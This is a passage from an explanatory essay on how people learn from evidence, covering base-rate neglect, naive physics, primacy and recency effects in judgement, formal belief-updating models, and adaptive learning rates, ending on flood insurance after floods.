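| Did not know the figures, and saw running totals | 41% |
| Correct answer | 41% |

The message in the second row did not identify the mistake, but it was enough to make people learn from the same rounds from which the first group had learned rather little. This was true even of people who had started with complete base-rate neglect. People had been able to learn all along but had seen no need to.

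Another version let people lock in an answer for all the remaining rounds, although this didn't let them go home sooner. Only half of those who knew the figures watched more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those who didn't. Some of this was sensible, since a person who knows the figures can work out the answer and needs less evidence. But those who began with complete base-rate neglect didn't watch noticeably longer than the others who knew the figures, and they learned less.

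The students who knew the figures did benefit later. In a final problem with new figures, which both groups now saw, 25% of them neglected the base rate, compared with 47% of the other group. Everyone had seen a clear summary of the earlier results before that problem, which gave the first group a chance to find out that their method was wrong, while the other group had only learned a number.

A second task gave similar results. People voted for either a sure $6 or a gamble that paid $10 or nothing, and the gamble went ahead only if a computer also voted for it. The computer voted for the gamble only when it would pay $10, so a vote for the gamble could never leave anyone with less than $6. Many people saw this as a choice between safety and risk. After 99 rounds, 57% of those who knew the full rules chose correctly, compared with 75% of those who had to learn from results. When Esponda and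 colleagues made the rules harder to read, people who knew them were less confident in their first choice, and 70% eventually chose correctly.

Esponda and colleagues use "mental model" broadly, for any misunderstanding that leaves out something important and makes people confident. This includes base-rate neglect, which isn't an error about the direction of cause and effect. Their participants gave up their wrong models much more easily than Berk's theory would allow, because a person who wonders whether they are wrong can change the model itself.

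A better causal model may help people get the answer right at the start. Ambuehl and colleagues report that Krynski and Tenenbaum (2007) added a reason for the false alarms, harmless cysts, to a standard problem about breast cancer screening, and that people then neglected the base rate less. In the usual version, a positive result has one visible cause and an unexplained error rate. With cysts added, it has two possible causes, and it is natural to ask which is more common. In the earlier screening example, that means comparing eight women who have cancer with 95 who would have cysts.

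### Naive physics

A lifetime of watching things move is not enough to correct some people's causal models of motion. In 1980 the psychologists Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green showed 47 students diagrams of balls travelling along curved paths and asked where the balls would go once nothing forced them to curve. The right answer is always a straight line, but 33% got it wrong for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*. Fifteen of the students had never studied physics, but 22 had taken a high school course and ten had taken at least one in college.

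McCloskey thought such answers came from the belief that a moving object contains a force that gradually runs down. Medieval scholars held a similar theory and called the force impetus. Carey (1986), in *Cognitive Science and Science Education*, describes another of McCloskey's problems, in which a ball rolls off a frictionless cliff at 50 miles an hour. The ball should follow a smooth curve, because it keeps its horizontal speed while gravity pulls it down faster and faster. About a quarter of people drew a path that ended in a straight drop and said the force carrying the ball forward had run out.

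The same idea appears when students draw the forces on a tossed coin as it rises. Many who have had a year of college physics draw two forces, gravity and the force of the throw, while physicists draw only gravity. As Carey puts it, the students believe there is "no motion without a force causing it". Under Newton's laws, only acceleration requires a force.

The belief that movement uses up force fits most of what people see. A box slides across the floor while someone pushes it and stops when they let go. Friction stops it, but friction acts on nearly everything people push and is easy to leave out of a causal model. Someone who never sees motion without friction will find the belief confirmed almost every time.

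People's answers don't steadily improve with experience. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, gave the curved tube problem to college students and to children aged 4 to 12. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, but school-aged children did worse. Children may pick up a false idea about motion that some of them later lose.

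### Theories or fragments

Psychologists disagree about whether people who make these mistakes have a theory. Carey compares the differences between students' and physicists' ideas to changes in the history of science. Aristotle's idea of motion covered growth and decay as well as movement, and he explained a stone's fall by its tendency to move toward its natural place. Galileo studied only movement through space and did not explain it by natural places. If students' ideas form a similarly coherent system, students will fit each new lesson into that system and misunderstand it.

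Stella Vosniadou defends a version of this view. She and William Brewer asked children about the shape of the earth. Some had evidently combined the round earth they were taught about with the flat ground they could see, and described a hollow ball with people living on a floor inside it. Most children's answers to a range of questions fitted one of a few such models.

Andrea diSessa argues that people have a large collection of small, separate intuitions, such as that more effort produces more result, or that motion dies away like the sound of a bell. Different questions bring out different intuitions. A person might draw an upward force on the coin because it seems balanced at the top of its flight, and balance needs two opposing forces. The same person may not use that idea when asked about the cliff.

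The two views make different predictions about consistency. Leiser (2001), in *Scattered naive theories*, sides with diSessa and cites several studies in which people's answers were inconsistent across motion problems. In one, people who watched animations of falling objects thought their own predictions looked unnatural and the correct paths looked right. *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* suggests this happens because people have several systems of physical knowledge, some more accurate than others, and use different ones for different tasks.

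Inconsistent answers are weaker evidence than they look, though, because there are many versions of the impetus theory, and someone whose answers don't fit the researcher's version may be consistently applying another. Both sides may also be right about different topics. Children hear a lot about the shape of the earth from adults, and Leiser accepts that ideas people take from their culture are often already organised.

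Leiser's interviews show that people may hold a causal belief confidently without having thought about how it works. One person explained that you catch a cold by going out in cold weather without proper clothes. Asked what then causes the cold, they first insisted that it wasn't germs, but a moment later suggested that germs get in because the body is busy keeping warm. They admitted that they had never thought about the process before, although they always dressed warmly on cool nights.

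The models of Spiegler and of Esponda and Pouzo assume that each person has a fixed set of possibilities and learns the numbers from experience. The person with the cold had a habit and two unconnected beliefs, and put the diagram together during the interview. If many everyday beliefs are like this, the models describe only some of them. Such beliefs may also be one reason why Ambuehl and Huang could not find a diagram, or a mixture of diagrams, that fit what their participants believed.

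## Primacy, or the excess weight of early evidence

Many of the students who judged Esponda and colleagues' projects had a wrong answer in mind before they saw any results. Evidence can also give people a wrong starting point, if the first few cases they meet happen to be misleading. This does no lasting harm if they give later cases their full weight, but early evidence often influences people more than equally strong evidence they meet later, which psychologists call a primacy effect.

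The best-known demonstration of primacy is in Solomon Asch's *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946). Asch read 34 people a list of words describing someone: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another 24 people heard the same words in reverse order. Everyone then wrote a sketch of the person and picked further traits from a checklist.

Most people in the first group described an able person whose faults didn't overshadow their merits, while most in the second described someone whose problems held back their abilities. Asch then read both lists to 24 new people, starting with the one that opened with "envious". Fourteen said their impression changed when they heard the second list, although it contained the same words. The other ten reported no change, and some said they had waited for the whole list before making up their minds.

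FORRT's online record *Forming impressions of personality* lists three attempts to repeat Asch's work. Two tested his separate claim that the word "warm" has a special influence. The third, by Sullivan (2018), tested word order and found a small primacy effect. *Matters Order* (2019) reports a strong primacy effect in three experiments with nearly 900 people that used tests designed to pick up quick, automatic reactions to a person.

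The effect is harder to detect when people have more information than words alone. In *Anchoring has little effect when forming first impressions of facial attractiveness*, 301 people saw six photographs of the same face. Their ratings were only 0.22 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 7, if the most attractive photographs came first. When another 307 people saw the photographs in random order, the early ones had no detectable influence.

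*There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) comes closest to everyday life. In this study, 1,395 people watched videos of others in ten situations and judged them. The researchers expected early judgements to be the most closely related to the overall impression, but later ones were. This suggests that Asch's result may not extend to people we can watch for a while. It doesn't prove that late behaviour counted for more, because a judgement of the tenth video can draw on the previous nine.

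### Successes, chips and plants

Edward Jones and colleagues (1968) had people watch someone attempt 30 problems and get 15 right. The successes came mostly early for some observers and mostly late for others. Those who saw more early successes thought the solver was more intelligent and remembered more correct answers. The paper's title calls this primacy effect "unexpected", and it does seem odd that people were less impressed by someone who improved.

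It is hard to say what the observers should have concluded, because a solver might really have become tired or learned from practice. Cameron Peterson and Wesley DuCharme (1967) avoided this problem by using coloured chips. People saw a series of chips and estimated the probability that they came from one urn rather than another. The first 30 chips favoured one urn, and the next 30 favoured the other just as strongly. After 60 chips the two urns were equally likely, but people still tended to favour the one the first 30 had suggested.

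With the urns described earlier, one 70% red and the other 30% red, six more reds than blues in the first 30 draws would give odds of about 161 to 1 in favor of the 70% red urn. Six more blues than reds in the next 30 would bring the odds back to exactly 1 to 1.

Dennis and Ahn (2001), in *Primacy in causal strength judgments*, found the same thing in beliefs about causes. Yale students read about 40 patients, one at a time, and learned whether each had eaten a fictional plant and whether each had a fictional reaction. The patients came in two blocks of 20:

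| | Ate it, reaction | Ate it, no reaction | Didn't eat it, reaction | Didn't eat it, no reaction | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive block | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Negative block | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Both blocks | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The plant appears to cause the reaction in the positive block and to prevent it in the negative block. Across all 40 patients, the plant and the reaction are unrelated. The students rated the plant on a scale from −100 (strongly inhibits) to 100 (strongly causes). In a later experiment, Dennis and Ahn doubled the number of patients and added a version that mixed the two kinds of evidence evenly.

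| Experiment | Positive block first | Negative block first | Evenly mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 students, 40 patients | 17.1 | −3.0 | – |
| 62 students, 40 patients | 12.2 | −6.8 | – |
| 42 students, 80 patients | 17.7 | −5.5 | 2.6 |

The order of the blocks moved the average rating by about 20 points. This was between 0.52 and 0.75 times the typical spread in people's answers, a medium to large effect. The students in the table rated more than one order. Among students who had so far seen only one, the averages were 14.8 and 1.5, a smaller difference that was only just statistically significant. An earlier study by Wasserman and colleagues, with 24 cases, had found no significant effect of order.

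The result is hard to explain with the Rescorla–Wagner model, in which people learn most from what surprises them. A patient who eats the plant and has the reaction is more surprising after 20 patients whose cases suggested the opposite, so the later block should have more influence. Dennis and Ahn simulated the 40-patient experiment with 18 combinations of settings, and the later block had more influence in 16 of them.

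### Why early evidence counts for more

One explanation is that people stop paying attention. In an extreme case described by the psychologist Craig McKenzie, Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 and 2,250 for the same numbers in reverse. The right answer is 40,320. Nobody had time to finish, so the numbers people reached first largely decided their answers.

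Yates and Curley (1986), in *Contingency judgment*, tested this explanation without time pressure. People judged whether two unrelated things went together, and gave more weight to the early cases. Some knew in advance that they would have to recall how often each combination had occurred. Yates and Curley concluded from the effect of this warning that primacy came from declining attention.

Offering money for accuracy, however, made no difference. Dennis and Ahn told some of the 62 students in their second experiment that they would earn $5 for accurate ratings, which meant within seven points of zero in both orders. Only 31% of these students earned the money, and order affected the group's ratings about as much as it affected everyone else's. Dennis and Ahn took this as evidence against tiredness or boredom. But students offered money only needed to get the answer right, whereas students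 warned about recall needed to keep track of every combination. Those who thought they already knew the answer after 20 patients had no obvious reason to watch the rest more closely, so their attention may have fallen because they had formed a belief.

Asch's preferred explanation was instead that early words change the meaning of later ones. People who heard "intelligent" first often took "impulsive" and "critical" as good qualities, while people who heard "envious" first took them as bad ones. He also asked 31 people to compare "critical" in a description of an intelligent person with "critical" in a description of an impulsive one, and all of them said it meant something different. One explained that the intelligent person would criticise constructively and the impulsive one "probably hurls criticism unthinkingly".

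In another experiment Asch split the original list in half and presented the halves as descriptions of two people. He then told the 52 listeners that both halves described the same person. Thirty-two of them had difficulty forming a single impression, mostly because the halves seemed contradictory. Only nine of 24 people who heard all six words as one description reported difficulty, and two of them mentioned a contradiction. This suggests that people who heard the whole list interpreted "critical", "stubborn" and "envious" to fit the favourable words before them.

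Yet primacy can occur when meanings stay fixed. In *Number averaging behavior* (1970), people saw a series of numbers and estimated the average at the end. They gave the early numbers more weight, much as people in other studies had done with personality traits. A 7 means the same after a 2 as after a 9, so primacy doesn't require a change of meaning. Such a change may still add to the effect when the evidence is a word like "critical".

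People may also understand a later item but decide that it doesn't count. When Asch put "evasive" at the end of a list of mostly good qualities, one listener left it out of their impression because the other traits fitted together so well. But the word changed another listener's "entire idea of the person", so a contrary item at the end can also overturn the impression formed from the earlier ones.

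Hendrick and Costantini (1970) found that a sharper clash between earlier and later words didn't produce more primacy, although it should if people discount later words because they clash with earlier ones. They also found that primacy disappeared when people had to say each word aloud, as one would expect if declining attention caused it. Declining attention is therefore the best-supported explanation for lists of words. Discounting may matter more when people have time to question the evidence, or a reason to defend their first opinion.

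These explanations are difficult to separate outside the laboratory. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) cite research in which first impressions biased job interviewers, and ratings of someone's work leaned towards whatever the rater had learned first. They also report that opening offers influence the final price in a negotiation even when the negotiators know the offers are unreliable, an effect that boredom is unlikely to explain.

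### Misreading what comes later

In a 1964 experiment by Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter, about 90 people watched blurred pictures come gradually into focus. Some began with a severe blur and others with a light one, but the pictures ended equally sharp for everyone. Fewer than a quarter of those who began with a severe blur identified the pictures, compared with more than half of those who began with a light one. Those who began with a severe blur seem to have formed wrong guesses from the extra, poorer evidence and then found them hard to drop.

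In *First Impressions Matter*, the economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag (1999) point out that these people may simply have ignored the later pictures. They model people who go further and misread evidence against their current belief as evidence for it. A person starts out thinking two hypotheses are equally likely and receives a series of signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with probability θ. They always read a signal correctly if it agrees with their current belief, but have probability q of misreading one that disagrees. They don't know they do this, and they apply Bayes' rule correctly to the signals they think they have seen.

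Suppose an observer is drawing balls in poor light from an urn that is either 60% red or 60% blue, so θ is 0.6. The urn is really the blue one, but the observer currently favours the red one. A red ball comes up with probability 1 − θ, and the observer sees it as red. A blue ball comes up with probability θ, and the observer sees it as red with probability q. The total probability that they see red is therefore:

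p = (1 − θ) + qθ

The observer's opinion depends only on how far the reds they think they have seen are ahead of the blues. If p is ½ or less, that lead is certain to return to zero sooner or later, and the observer gets a fresh chance to find the truth. If p is more than ½, the lead tends to grow. The chance that a lead of m ever returns to zero is then:

[(1 − p)/p]^m

This is less than 1, so the observer may never give up the false belief. The condition for a permanent error is therefore that p is more than ½:

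(1 − θ) + qθ > ½

qθ > θ − ½

q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

When θ is 0.6, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.2, or one sixth. An observer who misreads more than one in six of the balls that contradict their belief can become almost certain of the wrong urn and stay that way forever. When θ is 0.75, the threshold rises to one third, because stronger evidence takes more misreading to outweigh.

The table shows how often this happens to someone who starts with no opinion and sees an unlimited number of signals.

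| Share of contrary signals misread (q) | θ = 0.6 | θ = 0.67 | θ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| 1/3 | 26% | 12% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 34% | 24% | 13% |
| 3/4 | 38% | 31% | 22% |

If q were 1, the first signal would determine the person's belief for good, and the chance of a permanent error would be 1 − θ, the chance that the first signal was wrong. Starting with a mistaken opinion makes permanent error more likely. Rabin and Schrag consider someone who is already 60% sure of the false hypothesis, gets signals that are right about 55% of the time, and misreads a third of those that contradict this belief. This person has a nearly 80% chance of never changing their mind.

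An observer in the model who has only just changed their mind may also be less sure of their new belief than they should be. Suppose q is ½ and θ is 0.6, and the observer thinks they have seen three reds and two blues. They will be 60% sure of the red urn, whatever the order. But an outsider who knew about the misreading should consider what the observer believed when each ball appeared. If the three reds came first, the second and third may really have been blue, and the correct probability of the red urn is only about 47%. If the two blues came first, the observer has only just come to favour the red urn. The second blue may really have been red, and the correct probability is about 66%.

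The model leaves out some things that probably matter. Rabin and Schrag keep q the same however strongly a person believes something, although they expect people to misread more as they become more confident. Their observer also never reinterprets old evidence after changing their mind. And the model applies directly only to evidence that people can misread, which excludes Peterson and DuCharme's chips, which were not ambiguous, and the plain "yes" or "no" that Dennis and Ahn's students read on a screen.

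People could still overlook such evidence, and Rabin and Schrag say this would have similar effects. It would have to happen more often, though, because overlooking a blue ball leaves the reds' lead unchanged, while misreading one as red increases it. Each oversight therefore distorts the lead half as much as a misreading, so the threshold is twice as high, or one in three when θ is 0.6.

Agnew, Bateman and colleagues tested a related idea in an experiment about financial advice. In their model, people with limited memory use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe about an adviser. Almost two thirds of participants made choices consistent with this model. Clients often can't tell whether a piece of financial advice was good, so their first impression of the adviser can easily influence how they interpret it.

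### When early evidence deserves more weight

Later evidence sometimes repeats earlier evidence. If a manager reads three reports on an employee, and the second and third reviewers had read the first report, their agreement may add little. Similarly, an observer learns no more from looking at one red ball three times than from looking once. With the 70% and 30% urns, the probability of the first urn should stay at 70%, but an observer who counted the three looks as three balls would put it at 93%.

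Observers may also have a good reason to discount a change in someone's performance. If ability is stable, a person who solves the first problems and fails at the later ones has shown that they can solve such problems, and may just have lost interest. Practice on the later problems also can't explain the early successes. Jones's observers could have reasoned this way when they rated the solver's intelligence. This reasoning would not explain why they remembered more correct answers when the successes came early, because the solver got 15 right in either case.

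But stability only makes the order of the evidence irrelevant, as it was for the balls from a single urn, so it doesn't justify primacy on its own. Dennis and Ahn remark that it is easier to think of good reasons for favouring late evidence.

Asch's listeners might also have given the first word more weight because of a convention of conversation, though the evidence so far is against this. People often begin a description with what they think matters most, so a listener could sensibly treat the first word as the most important. McKenzie argues that many apparent errors in the laboratory come from assumptions like this, which work well in ordinary life and fail only because the experimenter has arranged things differently. Sullivan, however, looked for an explanation based on such conventions and found no support for one.

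It can also be reasonable to stop paying attention. Rabin and Schrag note that if evidence takes effort to process, a sensible person will often stop once they are fairly sure. Peterson and DuCharme's observers might have felt sure long before the thirtieth chip. This could justify ignoring the rest, but only if they had no reason to expect the later chips to be different.

### What weakens the effect

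People seem to give early evidence less weight if they expect to have to defend their conclusions. Philip Tetlock (1983) had people read the evidence in a murder case in different orders. Those told before reading that they would have to justify their judgement to someone else showed no primacy effect, while those told only afterwards were still influenced by the order. Accountability therefore seems to have changed how people took in the evidence.

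Mixing the evidence evenly also helps, as it did for Dennis and Ahn's students, when someone can control the order. A manager who reads good and bad reports about an employee in random order will still read one kind first, but is less likely to read a long run of either kind before forming an opinion.

Asking for a judgement after every item can replace primacy with recency. Stewart (1965) found that people who rated a person once, at the end of a list of traits, gave more weight to the early traits, but people who rated the person after each trait gave more weight to the late ones.

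## Recency, or the excess weight of late evidence

In a recency effect, late evidence influences people more than equally strong early evidence, as when some of Stewart's raters gave extra weight to late traits. The effect arises easily when someone keeps only a current opinion and adjusts it after each case.

### How a running estimate favours the latest cases

Suppose a commuter wants to know how often their bus is late but keeps no record. After each journey, they move their estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

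new estimate = old estimate + a × (observation − old estimate)

The observation is 1 if the bus was late and 0 if it was on time. The learning rate, a, lies between 0 and 1. The Rescorla–Wagner model works in much the same way.

As *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* points out, this rule produces a weighted average of past cases in which recent ones count more. Each update multiplies the old estimate by 1 − a, which shrinks the weight of every case already in it. A case k steps before the latest one therefore has a weight of:

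a × (1 − a)^k

If *a* is 0.3, the latest journey has a weight of 0.30, the one before it 0.21, and the one five journeys before the latest about 0.05. Recency arises because *a* stays constant. In an ordinary average, which follows the same rule, *a* is 1/n for the nth case and so keeps falling.

Suppose a bus is late 20% of the time, a commuter's estimate is correct, and each new journey has a weight, a, of 0.3. Three late buses in a row raise the estimate to 44%, 61% and then 73%. An ordinary average over 100 earlier journeys would have risen only to 22%. If lateness is random, the commuter can expect one or two such runs in 250 journeys, and each will briefly convince them that the service has got much worse. Even after thousands of journeys, their estimate will be as noisy as an average of about six.

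People can favour late evidence for other reasons too. A commuter may have forgotten last year's buses. Or they may remember every journey but base their prediction for tomorrow's bus on last week's journeys because they think the service has changed. All of these commuters might give the same answer, so experimenters need more than one question to tell them apart.

### Recency that depends on the question

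For *Flexible Use of Recent Information in Causal and Predictive Judgments* (2002), Matute, Vegas and De Marez showed students the records of 40 fictitious patients who had taken a medicine. The first 20 had an allergic reaction and the last 20 did not. Students who gave a single rating at the end chose an intermediate value, whether they were asked about the next patient, what caused the reactions, or how often the medicine and the reaction had occurred together. Students who predicted each patient's reaction ended with low ratings, in line with the recent cases. But those who rated after each patient how often the two had occurred together still took both halves into account.

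The students who gave a single rating only had to press a key to see the next patient, so inattention could have explained their ratings. Matute and colleagues had some of them also answer a yes-or-no question about each patient. These students' final ratings still reflected both halves.

Another experiment tested whether the students who made repeated predictions had forgotten the early patients. Just before the last question, some of them read that one of their patients was taking the medicine and wanted to know whether to expect a reaction. Their ratings rose to about the same level as those of students who had rated only once. Another group, which saw seven reactions followed by 33 patients without one, gave lower ratings after the same message, so the students weren't simply answering "fifty-fifty". They had kept the early evidence and used it when they thought it was relevant.

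The low predictions were probably not a mistake. If 20 reactions and 20 non-reactions came in random order, the chance of all the reactions coming first would be about one in 138 billion. Something had evidently changed, and the next patient would probably not react.

Collins and Shanks (2002) investigated why some causal experiments had found recency while others, including Dennis and Ahn's, had found primacy. They reproduced both results and traced the difference to how often they asked participants for a rating. Frequent ratings produced recency, but when participants gave only a single final rating, the recency effect disappeared and early cases counted. They proposed that people sometimes report how strong a causal link seems at the moment, and sometimes how much their opinion has changed since their last rating, or over the whole series if they gave no earlier rating.

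These experiments last minutes, while people usually judge a real medicine over days or weeks. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, had 186 people follow fictitious medicines on their phones. In one version, people saw 24 imagined days one after another, and in the other they saw one day's events on each of 24 real days. The medicine had no connection with a side effect in one half of the series (ΔP = 0) and a strong connection in the other (ΔP = 0.67). Some people saw the strong half first and others saw it last.

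The short version produced no significant order effect on any of five measures, while the long version produced a recency effect on four. The clearest result came from a question about the average over all 24 days, where the data were about 45 times as probable if order mattered as if it didn't. People couldn't reasonably have taken that question to be about the last few days, so they seem to have given late evidence too much weight. It is less certain that the longer period caused this, because no direct comparison between the two versions was statistically significant in the main analysis.

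Better memory for the late days doesn't seem to explain the recency effect. Rottman and Zhang showed people the scene that had accompanied each day and asked whether the medicine and the side effect had occurred. People did not remember the last day significantly better than the middle ones. In the short version, they remembered the first day especially well, but their judgements showed no primacy.

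They could also say whether the medicine's effect had grown stronger or weaker, even after 24 days. A commuter who kept only a running estimate could not say this about the buses, because each new estimate replaces the old one. People evidently keep some record of how things used to be, although in the long version their memories of individual days were too poor to reveal the change.

### The belief-adjustment model

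Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) tried to predict when people would show primacy and when recency. In their model, a belief S lies between 0 and 1, and each piece of evidence moves it:

S(k) = S(k − 1) + w(k) × [s(k) − R]

Here s(k) is the value of the kth item and R is what the person compares it with. When people weigh evidence for or against a claim, s(k) runs from −1 to 1 and R is 0. When they estimate something like an average, s(k) runs from 0 to 1 and R is their current estimate. The weight w(k) depends on the direction of the evidence:

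w(k) = β × [1 − S(k − 1)] if the evidence is positive

w(k) = α × S(k − 1) if the evidence is negative

The number α measures the person's sensitivity to negative evidence, and β measures sensitivity to positive evidence. Positive evidence closes part of the gap between the belief and 1, while negative evidence removes part of the belief. A stronger belief therefore falls more after negative evidence and rises less after positive evidence, which Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call a contrast or surprise effect in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*.

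Suppose a manager gives a project a 0.5 chance of success, and both sensitivities are 1. The manager then hears one piece of good news worth +0.5 and one piece of bad news worth −0.5.

| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news, then bad | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Bad news, then good | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The good news raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.75, half of the remaining distance to 1. The bad news then halves it to 0.375. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that raises a belief from 0.5 to 0.75 has a likelihood ratio of 3, and equally strong evidence against it would return the belief to 0.5. The manager's belief overshoots 0.5 whichever item comes first, because the first item makes the second a stronger contrast.

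For one positive item of size p and one negative item of size q, the gap between the two final beliefs is:

α × β × p × q

In the example, the gap is 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It doesn't depend on the starting belief, and it grows with the strength of either item. If both items are positive, each multiplies the remaining distance to 1 by a fixed factor, so their order makes no difference. Order also makes no difference when both items are negative.

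These calculations apply when people update after each item. Hogarth and Einhorn thought that people who give only one answer at the end often use the first item as a starting point and adjust once for all the others together, which favours the first. This is difficult if each item is a page of unfamiliar material, so people then update as they go, even if nobody asks for their opinion until the end. In a long series, which Hogarth and Einhorn took to mean 17 items or more, people tire and respond less to each new item. For evidence that points both ways, the model therefore predicts:

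| | An answer after every item | One answer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series | Shift towards primacy | Shift towards primacy |

The predictions for short series have been fairly accurate. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency when the evidence was mixed, and stronger recency when the items differed more in value, as the formula implies. The effect persisted after training on the task. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied the model to auditors, who gather evidence one piece at a time and often have to reconcile good signs with bad ones. Accounting researchers have used the model so widely that *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) is devoted to their studies.

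Job experience may not protect people from the recency effect. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts gave tax professionals information about ambiguous tax treatments. The order of the information affected the experienced professionals but not the inexperienced ones. The inexperienced professionals instead leaned towards what the client wanted, an influence the experienced ones resisted.

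The evidence on long series is more mixed. Peterson and DuCharme did find primacy with 60 chips, as did Dennis and Ahn with 80 patients. But Matute's students, who saw 40 patients, showed strong recency when they made a prediction for each one, and Rottman and Zhang found either no order effect or recency over 24 days. Tiredness can't easily explain these differences. The model may fall short partly because it doesn't allow for a person concluding that the world has changed.

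### When recent evidence deserves more weight

An observer who knows that somebody may have swapped the urn should trust old balls less. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives how much less, for a source that has a fixed probability H of switching before each new piece of evidence. If the observer currently gives the first urn a probability of p, then before the next ball appears they should change it to:

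p × (1 − H) + (1 − p) × H

Suppose an observer is 99% sure that balls are being drawn from an urn that is 70% red rather than one that is 30% red, and there is a one in five chance that the urns are swapped before the next draw. Before seeing the next ball, the observer should be only 79% sure. If the ball is blue, Bayes' rule lowers that to 62%, compared with 98% if the urns could not have been swapped. However many red balls the observer has seen, they should never be more than 80% sure before the next draw. If the chance of a swap were one in two, the earlier balls would provide no information about which urn the next ball will come from.

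In everyday life, people are not told H. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* gives the example of an unexpectedly bad pastry from a familiar bakery. The bakery may have hired a new chef, in which case the customer's earlier pastries are a poor guide to future ones. Or the usual chef may have had a bad day.

A constant learning rate handles this badly. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* gives the example of a share whose price varies around $10, with a standard deviation of $1, until an event such as a court ruling moves the average to $20. The table shows how traders with different learning rates would do.

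| Learning rate | Typical error in the estimated average before the jump | Average shortfall five days after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.23 | $5.90 |
| 0.3 | $0.42 | $1.68 |
| 0.9 | $0.90 | almost nothing |

A trader with a low rate estimates the average well while it is stable but takes weeks to accept the new one. A trader with a high rate adapts at once but chases every random movement. It would be better to have a low rate most of the time and raise it when something seems to have changed. The model in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* does this by setting:

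a = Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ

Here Ω is the probability that a change has just happened, given the latest observation, and τ measures how uncertain the learner already was about the average. After many days around $10, τ is small. A price of $10.50 is then ordinary, so Ω is close to zero and the estimate hardly moves. A price of $20 would be nearly impossible without a change, so Ω is close to 1 and the trader should discard almost all the earlier prices.

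Discarding old evidence is a mistake if the conditions that produced it will return. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* found that people adapted to changing risks by ignoring earlier experience, but noted that some changes are seasonal. Beer sells better in summer, so a shopkeeper ordering stock in May will learn more from last summer's sales than from last month's.

### Whether people adjust their learning rates

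Nassar and colleagues (2010) had people predict the next number in a series whose average occasionally jumped. People gave new numbers more weight just after a jump and less as the average held steady. This is roughly the correct weighting under the formula, although people differed considerably in how much they adjusted.

In a more recent test, Foucault, Weber and Hunt (2025), in *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, asked people to predict where on a ring the next beam from a star would land. For 30 people the star's average direction made sudden jumps, and for another 30 it drifted slightly each time. A large miss is good evidence of a jump, but much weaker evidence of change when the star only drifts. Everyone who watched the jumping star behaved more like a model that expected jumps than like one that expected drift, but only 10% of those who watched the drifting star did.

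People also had to choose between a narrow paddle, which earned more points if it caught the beam, and a wide one, which was safer. They switched to the wide paddle for about ten beams on average when the beams became more scattered, but for only about two after a jump in direction. They could therefore tell whether the star had become noisier or had turned.

But Foucault and colleagues had explained to participants beforehand how the star behaved, whereas a commuter or bakery customer has to work out the pattern alone. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, state that random noise should reduce the influence of a new event, while real change should increase it. Pulcu and Browning's participants were not told how the outcomes arose, and according to Foucault and colleagues, they learned faster when the outcomes were noisier. These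 participants may have mistaken large chance errors for real changes.

That would fit earlier work, described in *Demystifying excessively volatile human learning*, in which people seemed to assume by default that their surroundings could change abruptly, even when they were stable. Someone who assumes this will have too high a learning rate in stable conditions and will keep overreacting to runs like the commuter's three late buses. Many things do change outside the laboratory, so the recency seen in experiments may come from a sensible expectation applied where it doesn't hold.

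People can learn to do better in a particular setting. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* found that people came to distinguish noisier environments from quieter ones and adjusted their learning rates accordingly, even on their first attempts after returning to a familiar environment. But *Learning to Detect Change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) identifies a theme of several decades of research, that people respond only partially to how changeable and noisy a system is. If so, they will learn too fast where little changes and the evidence is noisy, and too slowly where change is common and the evidence is clear. For example, an investor who is slow to notice the end of a falling market misses the lowest prices, while one who decides too soon that it has ended buys shares that are still falling.

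People may also react too slowly when they have seen only a few cases. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. They changed their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but at about half the rate Bayes' rule required. A constant learning rate could produce both this slow updating and recency. A rate of 0.1 is too low for the second case in a stable series, where an ordinary average would use 0.5, and too high for the hundredth, where it would use 0.01.

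### Insurance after a flood

Serious floods are rare, so homeowners need decades of evidence to judge the risk, and giving too much weight to recent years can badly mislead them. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared the dates of large regional floods in the United States with the number of households that held flood insurance. The number of insured households rose sharply the year after a flood, then steadily fell to its earlier level. This number is a reasonable guide to how people see the risk because a government programme always offers the insurance and the price doesn't usually change much after a flood (American Economic Association, 2016).

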